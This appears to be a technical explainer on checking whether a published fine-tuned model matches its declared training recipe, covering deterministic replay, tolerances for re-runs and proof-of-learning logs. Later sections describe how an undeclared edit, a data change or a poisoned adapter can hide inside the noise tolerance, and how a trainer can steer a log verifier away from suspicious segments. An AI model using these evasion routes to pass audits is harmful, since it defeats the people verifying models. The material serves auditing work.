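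Rounding to whole numbers shows why the trainer can't simply log every direction. If the trainer gets 2.5000001 and the auditor gets 2.4999999, the trainer rounds up to 3 and the auditor would round down to 2. Copying the trainer's direction gives the auditor 3 as well. But if the trainer gets 3.0000001 and the auditor gets 2.9999999, both would already round to 3. The trainer rounded down, so an auditor who copied that direction would get 2. The trainer therefore logs a direction only near a midpoint, and the zone around the midpoint must be wide enough to cover the largest difference between the two GPUs.

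The researchers tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). They trained an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, an old language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. In every pairing the trainer and the auditor ended with identical weights. The same procedure without the log failed, because a few results always fell on opposite sides of a midpoint. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per training step, but the trainer can't predict which decisions will need correcting, so it has to log millions of them.

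Storage is the main limitation. The compressed log for GPT-2 takes 18–20 megabytes per step, or roughly 40 gigabytes for one pass over 1.1 million tokens. The log grows with the number of values the layers produce, so for the fine-tune in the manifest it would probably reach around 10 terabytes. Rounding and logging added 20–40% to the trainer's time and 30–70% to the auditor's. Most GPUs are also much slower in 64-bit arithmetic than in the 16-bit formats common in fine-tuning. Srivastava and colleagues did not adapt the method to training on several GPUs.

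The trainer has to cooperate from the beginning, and the auditor has to trust the log to some extent. If $n$ results fall close enough to a midpoint for the auditor to accept rounding in either direction, a dishonest trainer could in principle compute up to $2^n$ variants of the model and release the one it prefers. All of them come from the declared data and recipe, so the researchers argue that the trainer could not use this to insert a backdoor of its choice. The argument seems right for a particular backdoor, but they leave open what else a trainer could achieve by choosing among the variants.

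### Emulating the original GPU

If the publisher kept no such log, a verifier can try to imitate the publisher's GPU. *Hawkeye* does this for tensor cores. The researchers fed them small matrices designed so that the output reveals one property of the hardware at a time.

To find out how many binary digits the tensor core keeps, the researchers made it compute $1 - 1 + 2^{-c}$ for larger and larger $c$. The exact answer is $2^{-c}$, but once $c$ is too large, the hardware drops the small term before the ones cancel and outputs zero. Other tests recover the order of the additions, the rounding rule and the treatment of numbers near zero. For 16-bit inputs, a Hopper GPU adds sixteen products at a time, compared with eight on an Ampere GPU, and keeps one more binary digit. The researchers built these rules into a program for ordinary processors, which matched the GPUs exactly on 100,000 random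 multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

The publisher doesn't have to do anything during training, since the emulator needs only the type of GPU. But the emulator covers only matrix multiplication. To repeat a whole fine-tune, a verifier would also need the exact behavior of attention and the other kernels, including how they divide large matrices into tiles. Emulation also cannot recover the order of atomic additions, so the original run must still have been deterministic.

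The method is also far too slow for whole runs. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, or about 3 billion operations per second. At that speed, one step of the fine-tune in the manifest would take about two days, and all 1,250 steps would take about seven years. The researchers expect a GPU version to be faster. For now, the method is better suited to settling a dispute about a single operation than to repeating a fine-tune.

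### One order on every machine: RepOps and Open-1B

Gensyn's library RepOps makes every supported machine compute in the same way from the start. Donaghy and colleagues describe its rules:

- Every sum has one fixed order, even where the hardware would be faster with another.
- Multiplication and addition are always separate instructions, never fused.
- Numbers very close to zero become zero on all machines, as on Apple's GPUs.
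- Averages use multiplication by a precomputed reciprocal instead of division, because processors and NVIDIA GPUs otherwise handle division differently.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence.

The publisher has to train with RepOps, and the auditor has to replay the training with it. The auditor can then use an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor, and the publisher doesn't need a rounding log.

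Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, the 1.6-billion-weight model whose training outsiders can check step by step. That was a pre-training run on 400 billion tokens, but every part of the method would also apply to a fine-tune.

Gensyn defines the training data as one numbered sequence of windows, each with 4,097 tokens. Three random generators determine the sequence: one chooses which source supplies the next document, one orders the files within a source, and one orders the documents within a file. Their seeds come only from the training seed, fixed names and counters. The software then assigns each window to a GPU based on the window's number. Window 60 goes to GPU 12 if there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 4 if there are eight, but it belongs to the same training step either way. A small record of the current position lets an auditor resume the sequence at any checkpoint.

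**Gradients.** Gensyn trained on six machines with eight GPUs each. Each machine added its GPUs' gradients in order of GPU number. If $g_0$ to $g_5$ are the resulting gradients of the six machines, they combined them as

$$\big((g_0+g_1)+(g_2+g_3)\big)+(g_4+g_5).$$

This fixed grouping took 2.8 seconds for a typical block of gradients, compared with 0.8 seconds for NVIDIA's communication library, which chooses its own order.

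After each of the 80,957 steps, the software hashed the data batch, the weights, the optimizer state and the gradients. Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the step time, mainly because the software first copied everything from the GPU to the CPU. The run stopped and restarted several times, and each time the team repeated some steps from the last checkpoint and confirmed that the hashes matched. This is good evidence that training was deterministic on Gensyn's own cluster, but not that different types of hardware would produce the same results.

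**Replay on one device.** Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps. From there, an auditor can replay a step as follows:

1. Load the weights and the optimizer state and find the position in the data stream.
2. Compute the gradient for the first GPU's share of the batch, then for the second GPU's share, and so on through all 48.
3. Add these gradients in the same order as the cluster did. The program needs to keep only a few partial sums at a time and can move those it isn't using to disk.
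4. Update the weights and compare the hash with the published one.

Eight H100 GPUs processed 42,100 tokens per second during training, so one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step of 4.7 million tokens. To check a step between two checkpoints, the auditor has to start from the earlier checkpoint and replay the steps up to it. A full stretch of 100 steps would take about a day, and the whole run would take more than two years on one H100.

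**Cost.** Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with a well-optimized PyTorch version of the same model in bfloat16, without hashing in either:

| | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, bfloat16 | 288,000 tokens per second | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, bfloat16 | 23,600 (12.2 times slower) | 129,100 (8.8 times slower) |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers | 42,100 (6.8 times slower) | 217,500 (5.2 times slower) |

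The gap narrows with more machines partly because PyTorch loses more of its speed to the slow network between them. The released run also hashed every step, which reduced its speed to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch without hashing.

Gensyn chose 8-bit integers to reduce the overhead. Tensor cores can multiply them and add the products as 32-bit integers without rounding, so the order of the additions inside the tensor core doesn't affect the result. But using 8-bit integers left Open-1B's final loss about 0.2 higher than the bfloat16 version's, a considerable difference for models of the same size trained on the same data. Training was also slow, which limited Open-1B to a tenth of the tokens that Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo scores 31.9.

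A slowdown of this size matters much less for a small fine-tune. If the factor of 12.2 held for the run in the manifest, it would take five and a half hours instead of 27 minutes, which most publishers could accept. Trust may be a greater concern. Gensyn builds products for verifying machine-learning work, so it has a commercial interest in presenting exact replay as necessary, and the paper calls RepOps a proprietary library. An auditor who uses RepOps to check Open-1B relies on software from the company under audit. With the published hashes, the auditor could instead check the run using an independent implementation of the same rules.

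### Exact sums

Avoiding rounding within the sum also makes the order irrelevant, and for some number formats this now takes much less compute than RepOps. Rhyner and colleagues work with MXFP4, a format with four-bit numbers. The possible sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, which is a power of two. If all scales are equal, every product is a whole number of units of 0.25, with a maximum size of 144 units. A sum of 4,096 products then cannot exceed 589,824 units. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every integer up to about 16.8 million, so the GPU never has to round, whatever order it adds in.

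When the scales differ, the smallest unit shrinks and the total may no longer fit in the available digits. The CertiSum system therefore computes an upper bound for each sum from a few statistics of the inputs. If the bound is below the limit, the GPU's normal result is exact. If not, CertiSum recomputes the sum with wider numbers or integers. In one test on web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results fit in the available digits. Sums that span several GPUs stay exact until the end, so the number of GPUs does not change the result either.

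The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model for 200 steps on GPUs from AMD and from NVIDIA, using one GPU and then four. The losses matched at every step, and the final weights and optimizer states had the same hashes. With the manufacturers' own software, the loss on web text differed between the two brands by a median of 0.75% and by as much as 13%. For the larger inputs they timed, each step of exact 4-bit training took 12–61% longer than the same training without exactness, but no longer than a step of ordinary bfloat16 training.

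The publisher again has to use the system from the start, and both sides need recent GPUs that support the format. Most fine-tunes still train in bfloat16, whose numbers have more digits and a much wider range, so their sums often wouldn't fit. The researchers expect that even an 8-bit version of the format would need the slower exact calculation more often.

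## Judging a re-run that comes close but does not match

Few publishers train with any of these systems. Most release only a final checkpoint trained with ordinary kernels, so even a faithful re-run ends at slightly different weights. To decide whether the difference is noise, the verifier needs a measure that responds to the fine-tuning rather than to the base model, and needs to know roughly how much honest runs differ from one another.

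### Comparing updates instead of weights

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles), as two long unrelated lists nearly always are. Applied to whole checkpoints, it is misleading. Suppose the base model's weights have a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 100, and two fine-tunes each add an update of norm 2. If the fine-tunes end 0.4 apart, the cosine between their updates is

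$$1 - \frac{0.4^2}{2\times 2^2} = 0.98.$$

Now suppose the two updates have nothing to do with each other. Their cosine is 0 and the models are 2.83 apart. But if the updates are also orthogonal to the base, the cosine between the full sets of weights is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+2^2} \approx 0.9996.$$

The full weights of the closely related pair have a cosine similarity of 0.99999, so a report that two models are "99.96% similar" shows only that they share a base. Updates in released models are also small relative to the base. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared seven released instruction-tuned models with their bases and found updates of 1–13% of the base's norm. The full weights of each model and its base had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

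The verifier should therefore subtract the base from both models first. If $u$ is the released model's update and $v$ the re-run's, the useful measures are:

- The relative distance, $\lVert u-v\rVert / \lVert u\rVert$. It is 0.2 for the close pair above and 1.41 for the unrelated one.
- The cosine between $u$ and $v$. This ignores size, so if a publisher doubled an honest update before release, the cosine would still be 1, while the relative distance would be 0.5.
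- Both of these for each weight matrix separately, which shows where the models differ.
- The difference in output probabilities on fixed prompts.

For the last measure, both models should read the same stored text instead of writing their own answers. If $p_i(w)$ and $q_i(w)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $w$ at position $i$, a standard summary over $N$ positions is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence,

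$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{w} p_i(w)\,\log\frac{p_i(w)}{q_i(w)},$$

which is zero only if the probabilities agree everywhere. Dividing it by the divergence between the released model and the base gives a counterpart to the relative distance.

The verifier should save the re-run in the release's number format before subtracting one set of weights from the other, or storage rounding will count as a difference. Rounding matters most for small updates. In the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that 39% of the entries in the update were exactly zero because the checkpoints before and after that stage stored identical values.

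For LoRA adapters, the update is the product $BA$, including the adapter's scale setting. Comparing $B$ with $B$ and $A$ with $A$ doesn't work, as Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, explain, because for any invertible matrix $C$

$$BA = (BC)(C^{-1}A).$$

Doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$, for example, leaves the model unchanged but moves both factors a long way.

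### How far apart repeated fine-tunes land

Several recent studies fine-tuned the same base model repeatedly with different seeds and compared the updates. Altaf trained all the weights of two small language models. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on solutions to math problems. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) used adapters to predict brain responses, and *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) fine-tuned models that match images with text.

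| Study | Training | Cosine between updates | Agreement in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altaf | All weights, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.08–0.19 | Not compared |
| Altaf | All weights, SmolLM2-360M | 0.33–0.42 | Not compared |
| Nikolich and colleagues | LoRA, Qwen3-4B | 0.07–0.36, higher at higher learning rates | Almost no rise in loss halfway between the two models |
| *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* | LoRA, 15 seeds | 0.026 | Changes in predictions correlate at 0.93 |
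| *Platonic Task Arithmetic* | Low-rank updates, image–text models | 0.14–0.24 | Changes in image–text matching have a cosine of 0.93–0.97 |

Altaf's second runs also drew a new sample of the same kind of data, so repeats on identical data would probably give higher cosines. These cosines are still far above the 0.001–0.006 that Altaf found between models trained on different kinds of data, such as instructions and Python code. Kawamoto and colleagues suggest that the values are positive because all runs from one base on one task start with the same average gradient. In a simplified model of training, each update keeps a component in that direction. A clearly positive cosine is thus good evidence of the same base and a similar task, but it does little to identify the exact dataset.

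Changing the seed can alter an adapter more than changing the training data does. The rows of $BA$ are combinations of the rows of $A$. The seed sets the initial values of $A$, and training changes them little. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026), a study of medical image models, measured relative differences of 0.21–0.39 between adapters trained with one seed on different data, and 1.08–1.10 between adapters trained on the same data with different seeds. A verifier who set the tolerance wide enough to allow for a new seed would therefore accept a model trained on the wrong data with the right seed. The study concludes that the distance between seeds is not a valid noise floor for adapters.

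The verifier should vary only what is unknown. If the publisher disclosed the seeds, every re-run should use them, and only the hardware, the number of GPUs and any undocumented software versions should change. If the seed is missing, the search over common seeds may work even for a merged adapter, because the initial $A$ from the correct seed should span nearly the same space as the rows of the update, as long as $A$ changed little during training.

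Some quantities are much less sensitive to the seed. The norm of Altaf's updates changed by little more than 1% between repeats. Nikolich and colleagues found that the strongest direction in which each update changes a matrix's output agreed at 0.99 across seeds, while the matching input direction agreed at only 0.07. Output probabilities are another option, but the table supports them only indirectly because none of these studies compared a language model's token probabilities across seeds.

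A usable tolerance has to be larger than the largest honest error and smaller than the distance between independently trained models, as Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Proof-of-Learning*. Even with a known seed, there may be little room between the two. They trained a small image classifier from scratch, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and data order. The result was 96% as far from the original as two independently trained models were from each other, which leaves almost no room for a tolerance. With deterministic operations, the figure was 57%. It was 19% for the repeated fine-tunes in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which leaves far more room.

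### Setting the tolerance with few re-runs

A tight tolerance raises the risk of a false alarm, in which the verifier rejects an honest model, and a loose one raises the risk of missing a real departure from the recipe. A simple way to control false alarms is to use one re-run as a reference, make $n$ more, and set the tolerance to the largest distance between any of them and the reference. An honest release made under the same range of conditions is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it lies farthest away is

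$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With four re-runs in total, $n$ is 3 and the verifier would reject one honest publisher in four. Reducing this to 5% takes 20 re-runs. The imaginary adapter in the manifest trains in about 27 minutes, so 20 re-runs would take nine GPU-hours. The Open-R1 model would take about 6,800 GPU-hours, which would cost $13,600 at $2 per GPU-hour.

A verifier with fewer runs can assume that honest distances follow a normal distribution and add a margin to their average. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the margin is about 3.4 standard deviations with three measured distances and 1.8 with nineteen. The standard deviation is hard to estimate from three runs. In the Greek fine-tunes of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, three seeds gave test scores with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

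*SciCheck* sets its tolerance at ten times the largest honest error, a rule designed for short stretches of training. That margin is too wide for a whole re-run. If honest runs have a relative distance of 0.2, the tolerance would be 2, and even an unrelated update of the same size, with a relative distance of 1.41, would pass.

Distances can be much steadier than scores. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned an image model 50 times with different seeds. The resulting models lay 13.133 from their common center, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. The norm and the angle between models were also nearly constant within each layer. If language models behave similarly, a few re-runs are enough to measure the distance for one setup. But changing the setup can shift the distance much more, as in the 40% rise when the work was divided differently among the GPUs. A verifier who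 can do four re-runs should therefore probably spread them over different machines or layouts instead of repeating one setup.

One unusual reference run can also make the calibration inaccurate. *SciCheck* tuned its statistical test of training records to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs. With new reference runs, the test rejected 5.2–9.6% of honest runs on average, depending on the type of model, mostly because one reference run of each type was atypical.

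Test scores are a poor basis for a tolerance. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, had a variance of 18.2 over five seeds, which is a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate how many seeds per recipe it takes to detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes with 90% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm:

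$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 4.4$, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. The researchers could not run that many in either case. A verifier is in a worse position because there is only one released model, and extra re-runs cannot average out the random variation in that model's own training. Even a verifier who knew the distribution of honest results perfectly could reliably detect only a shift of about $3.24\,\sigma$, or 14 points, or more.

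### What can hide inside the tolerance

Return to the model with an update of norm 2, and suppose honest re-runs end between 0.36 and 0.44 from the reference, with an average of 0.4. The publisher adds an undeclared edit of norm 0.1. If the edit is orthogonal to the noise, as an unrelated change nearly always is, the distance becomes

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.412.$$

The edited model is well inside the range for honest runs. An increase of 3% would stand out only if the distances for honest runs varied as little as those of Jang and colleagues, and the verifier would have to match the publisher's setup closely to use that increase as evidence.

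Comparing each matrix separately helps if the edit is concentrated in a few matrices. Suppose the update and the noise are spread evenly over 100 matrices, so that honest runs differ by 0.04 in each. An edit of norm 0.1 in a single matrix raises the distance there to 0.108, which is easy to see. The same edit spread over all 100 matrices raises each distance only to 0.041.

Small edits can still matter. Altaf reports that the whole DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B changed the weights by only 0.4% of their norm, which is 0.4 on the scale of this example. An edit's effect also depends much more on its direction than on its size. Altaf added a random update to Qwen3-0.6B, with the same norm in each matrix as the model's real post-training update, and accuracy on a set of school math problems fell from 59.5% to 4–6%. The instruction-tuned model, which has the real update, scored 64.5%.

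Changes to the data can be just as hard to detect. Nikolich and colleagues trained one adapter on all the solutions in their dataset and another, with the same seed, on only the correct ones. The cosine similarity between the two updates was 0.977, almost the same as the 0.98 of the honest pair in the first example. If honest re-runs differ by that much, a verifier could not tell whether the publisher had filtered the data as described. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar problem for statistics computed from the weights alone. On a 7-billion-weight model, 11 of 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest of four clean ones.

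A close match therefore supports the declared base, the general kind of data and the main settings, but does not rule out a small addition. If the verifier suspects that the publisher also trained on a particular second dataset, they can fine-tune the base on that dataset and compute the inner product of the resulting update with the unexplained difference $u - v$. Kawamoto and colleagues use inner products in this way to detect known adapters in a sum of several. Noise contributes little in any one direction, so the test can detect an addition too small to stand out in the total distance. However, two updates from one base tend to correlate anyway, so the verifier also needs to know what inner product to expect from an honest release.

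### Finding the cause of a mismatch

If the distance exceeds the tolerance, the most likely explanation is often a wrong setting in the re-run. The cheapest checks should come first.

1. Compare the first step's loss and gradient norm, if the publisher logged them. A wrong loss points to the base model, the first batch, the chat template or the loss mask. If the loss agrees and the gradient norm doesn't, the cause may be the adapter's starting values or a mistake in how the code scales the gradient.

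2. Follow the log to the point where the runs separate. A break at the start of the second epoch suggests a difference in shuffling, and a break where the publisher resumed from a checkpoint suggests lost state. *SciCheck* also records how far the weights move at each step. If that differs while the gradient norm agrees, the learning rate or the optimizer is probably wrong. The later growth of the gap is less informative. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) changed a single example in pre-training, and the loss drifted away from that of an unchanged twin in the same way whether the new example was fluent English or random characters.

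3. Compute the cosine between the full weights of the release and the base. Here the whole-weight measure is useful, because a low value suggests the wrong parent. Altaf independently noticed the mistaken base of the OLMo 2 1B fine-tune in this way: the cosine was 0.00 with the main version of the base and 0.995 with the last checkpoint of another branch. The difference between the two unrelated models still had singular values much like those of a real fine-tuning update, so looking at the update alone would not have revealed the error. A low cosine with matching outputs suggests that someone has rearranged the network, since reordering its attention heads consistently moves the weights without changing any prediction.

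4. Compare the norms of the two updates. A different norm suggests a wrong learning rate, a wrong number of steps, or an update that the publisher rescaled. Rescaling leaves the cosine unchanged, whereas a tenfold change in learning rate roughly tripled the norm in the experiments of Nikolich and colleagues and reduced the cosine to about 0.55. Repetition leaves a mark too. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), one factor of the adapters had a norm of 14.4–15.2 after about eight passes over the same solutions, 11.7 after five, and at most 8.6 in the other adapters of the same rank.

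5. Look at each matrix. If the release changes matrices that the re-run left alone, the publisher attached adapters in other places or trained more of the model. A large difference in only one or two matrices could mean a later edit.

6. If the norms agree but the cosine is low everywhere, compare the output probabilities. Similar outputs suggest a different seed or data order, especially with adapters. Different outputs make the data the main suspect.

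After each correction, the verifier should repeat the training and measure the distance again. If no plausible correction brings the distance within the tolerance, the verifier can report which settings did not reproduce the file and ask the publisher for a log of the run.

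## Proof-of-learning: repeating parts of a logged run

A log makes the verifier's job easier because the verifier no longer has to get from the base to the published weights in a single run. If the publisher saved checkpoints during training, the verifier can load any of them, repeat the next few steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues proposed this method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021 for settling disputes over who trained a stolen model and for checking the work of untrusted machines that share a training job.

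### What the trainer saves

In the original protocol, the training log contains:

- the weights after every $k$-th step
- the row numbers of the examples in each batch
- a hash of those examples
- the settings at each step, such as the learning rate

Only the weights take up much space in the log. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it or its signature with a timestamp. Nobody else can then copy the log and claim to have had it first.

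A trainer with private data can hold back the examples until the verifier asks for them. The published hashes prevent the trainer from substituting other examples later. If the verifier checks $Q$ segments of $k$ steps in each of $E$ epochs, and an epoch has $S$ steps, the share of the dataset that the trainer has to reveal is on average

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}.$$

The fine-tune in the manifest has one epoch of 1,250 steps, so checking five segments of ten steps would reveal 4% of the data, or 1,600 of the 40,000 conversations. This could suit a publisher who isn't allowed to release a whole dataset, but the verifier would not see the other 96%.

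### How the verifier checks the log

1. Check the signature, decrypt the log and confirm that the starting weights are legitimate.
2. For each segment, compute the distance between its first and last checkpoints, which is the size of that segment's update.
3. In each epoch, choose the $Q$ segments with the largest updates.
4. For each chosen segment, check the hashes of the examples, load the first checkpoint and repeat the $k$ steps with the logged batches and settings.
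5. Compare the result with the logged checkpoint at the end of the segment. If the distance exceeds the tolerance $\delta$, reject the log.

Jia and colleagues check only some segments because repeating all of them would take as much computation as the training. They choose the largest updates because honest training tends to change the weights in small steps. Someone who fakes a log for a stolen model can train honestly from a random start for a while, but the logged weights must eventually jump to the stolen ones. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, this jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models. Checking the single largest step of each epoch was enough to find it, whereas the same number of randomly chosen checks would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. However, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken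 Than You Think* that a trainer who knows the rule can steer the verifier toward harmless segments.

Checking the steps with the largest updates can also miss some departures from the recipe. Xia and colleagues ranked the steps in fine-tunes of 7-billion-weight models by how unusual their loss changes and update sizes were. The top 15% of the ranking contained 9 of the 15 steps with a quadrupled learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 steps in which the trainer had skipped the update.

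For a small fine-tune, the verifier can repeat every segment instead of choosing among them. This takes about as much computing as one complete re-run (27 minutes for the adapter in the manifest), and several GPUs can work on different segments at once. The verifier should go through each segment only once. Xia and colleagues' program replayed 395 steps to check all of a 100-step run, because it treats every step as a separate target, returns to the preceding checkpoint each time, and sometimes rechecks the previous segment.

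The last logged checkpoint also has to produce the published file. If the publisher merged an adapter or rounded the weights before release, the verifier should do the same to that checkpoint and compare the result's hash with the published file's.

### Reproduction error and the reference distance

Let $W_{t+k}$ be a logged checkpoint and $W'_{t+k}$ the weights that the verifier gets by repeating $k$ steps from $W_t$. The reproduction error of the segment is

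$$\varepsilon(t) = d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance, such as the ordinary Euclidean one. The reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance between two models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights and different batches. In symbols, the condition on the tolerance from the previous section is

$$\max_t\, \varepsilon(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}.$$

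The largest reproduction error divided by $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the normalized error, which has to be well below 1.

The small image classifier that Jia and colleagues trained was ResNet-20, and the data was CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten categories. Training took 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. The error was far smaller for single steps than for the whole run:

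| What the verifier repeats | Normalized error, Euclidean distance | Normalized error, largest difference in any one weight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.769 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations in both runs | 0.569 | 0.307 |
| Single steps, each from a logged checkpoint | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When checking single steps, a verifier could set the tolerance at 100 times the largest honest error, and that tolerance would still be a tenth of the reference distance.

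The trainer does not have to save every step to benefit. Many people save a checkpoint after each epoch anyway, and with those checkpoints alone the error was smaller than for a whole run with deterministic operations. In these experiments, which used the PyTorch of late 2020, deterministic operations also slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the error for a larger classifier, ResNet-50, probably because PyTorch's settings did not control the main source of randomness. With current software, however, Xia and colleagues found that deterministic fine-tunes predicted the next token as accurately as ordinary ones, to within 0.011 percentage points.

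The right tolerance depends on the hardware, model, data, training settings and segment length, so the verifier has to calibrate it before looking at the log. Jia and colleagues suggest starting with the average size of a few training updates. Fang and colleagues object that nobody has a precise enough model of training noise to choose the best value. They also argue that the verifier should choose $k$, the interval between saved checkpoints, because a trainer could otherwise save rarely and force the verifier to accept a wide tolerance.

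### Why short segments solve the noise problem

Take the earlier example of a rounding difference that grows by 1% per step, and suppose that every step also adds a new difference of size $r$ in the same direction. After $k$ steps the total is

$$r\,\frac{1.01^k - 1}{0.01}.$$

This is about $10.5\,r$ after 10 steps and 2.1 million times $r$ after 1,000. Real differences stop growing long before they reach the second figure, once the two runs are as far apart as unrelated models. Loading a logged checkpoint resets the difference to zero, so a verifier who divides the 1,000 steps into 100 segments never has to allow for more than $10.5\,r$.

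Jia and colleagues make the same point with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. If each step adds independent noise of the same kind, the entropy of the training path grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. They conclude that nobody can repeat a whole run exactly. That is true only if the noise is unavoidable, but the exact replays of whole runs in earlier sections show that deterministic software can remove it.

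Short segments also weaken the conclusion slightly, because the verifier allows a new error of up to $\delta$ in each one. A log can therefore pass even if it contains many small departures that all push the weights in the same direction.

### A hash in place of a random start

Even if every segment is genuine, the log proves little if the starting weights are not what the trainer claims. Someone could take a stolen model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. Proof-of-learning therefore requires evidence of where the first checkpoint came from.

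If training began from random weights, the verifier uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to estimate how likely it is that each layer's initial weights came from the distribution the trainer claims. The test is sensitive to even a little training. On average, ResNet-20 failed it after seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both models were barely better than guessing.

If training began from an existing model, the protocol also requires a log for that model, and for any model it started from. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. A genuine log can fail verification by chance, and a longer chain makes a failure more likely. If each of three logs has a 95% chance of passing, all three pass only 86% of the time.

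For a fine-tune of a public model, a hash of the base weights can replace both the statistical test and the earlier logs. The base model's developer publishes the hash, and the verifier checks that the logged run starts from weights that match it. This prevents the trainer from cheating by choosing favorable starting weights.

An adapter also has its own starting values. The verifier can check that $B$ is zero at the first checkpoint, then regenerate $A$ from the disclosed seed and compare it bit for bit with the $A$ in that checkpoint. If the publisher did not record the seed, the statistical test can at least show whether $A$ looks like fresh random numbers.

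The hash only identifies the base. Evidence for how its developer trained it is a separate matter.

This limitation matters for uses such as the public trust that Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. The trust would license training data to AI developers and use proof-of-learning to check that they had trained on nothing else. A hash of the base would not be enough, because the developer could have trained the base on private data, so the log would have to go back to random weights. Few base models have such a log, but Donaghy and colleagues published one for Open-1B, so a logged fine-tune of that model could have a complete record back to its random initial weights.

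Chan and colleagues also expect commercial developers to resist handing over intermediate weights. Encryption does not fully solve this, because the verifier has to decrypt the weights to repeat any steps. Chan and colleagues suggest that the trust either run the checks itself, in secret, or use outside verifiers with a legal duty of confidentiality. A publisher who has already released the final weights has less to protect.

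### A tighter tolerance for fine-tunes

A fine-tune moves the weights so little that the condition $\delta < d_{\text{ref}}$ is too weak. Suppose the update in the earlier example, which had a norm of 2, took 1,000 steps with a checkpoint saved every 10, and each of the 100 segments moved the weights equally far. That distance would be 0.02 if all the segments moved in the same direction, and 0.2 if their directions were all at right angles. Two fine-tunes with different seeds would end roughly 2.5 apart, assuming a cosine of 0.2 between their updates. A tolerance of 1 would therefore satisfy the condition, but it would also accept a log in which the weights did not move at all during a segment.

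The verifier should therefore also compare the reproduction error with the size of the segment's update, and keep the tolerance well below that size. If the reproduction error of an honest run is too large for this, the only remedies are to reduce the noise or to find a segment length at which the update is larger relative to the error.

### What a checkpoint must contain and how much space it takes

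Jia and colleagues describe their protocol for the simplest optimizer and save only the weights. Weights alone are not enough for AdamW, which also keeps running averages. A verifier who restarted those averages from zero would take a different step than the original run. Chan and colleagues therefore include the optimizer's state in the log. The full training checkpoints of Xia and colleagues, described earlier, also hold the step counters and the position in the learning-rate schedule.

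For $N$ trainable weights, $T$ steps and $b$ bytes per weight, the log takes up approximately

$$\frac{T}{k}\; b\, N.$$

Mixed-precision training with AdamW typically keeps a 16-bit copy of each weight (2 bytes), a 32-bit copy (4 bytes) and two 32-bit averages (8 bytes), which makes 14 bytes. For 1,000 steps with a checkpoint every 10, this gives:

| | Full fine-tune, 8 billion weights | Adapter, 40 million trainable weights |
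|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 112 GB | 560 MB |
| 100 checkpoints | 11.2 TB | 56 GB |

The adapter's log fits on an ordinary laptop because the base weights never change, so the publisher doesn't have to save them again. The full fine-tune's log is about 700 times the size of the released model in 16-bit format. Leaving out the 16-bit copy, which the verifier can regenerate by rounding the 32-bit one, reduces the full fine-tune's log to 9.6 TB and the adapter's to 48 GB. The row numbers and hashes add well under a megabyte for batches of 32.

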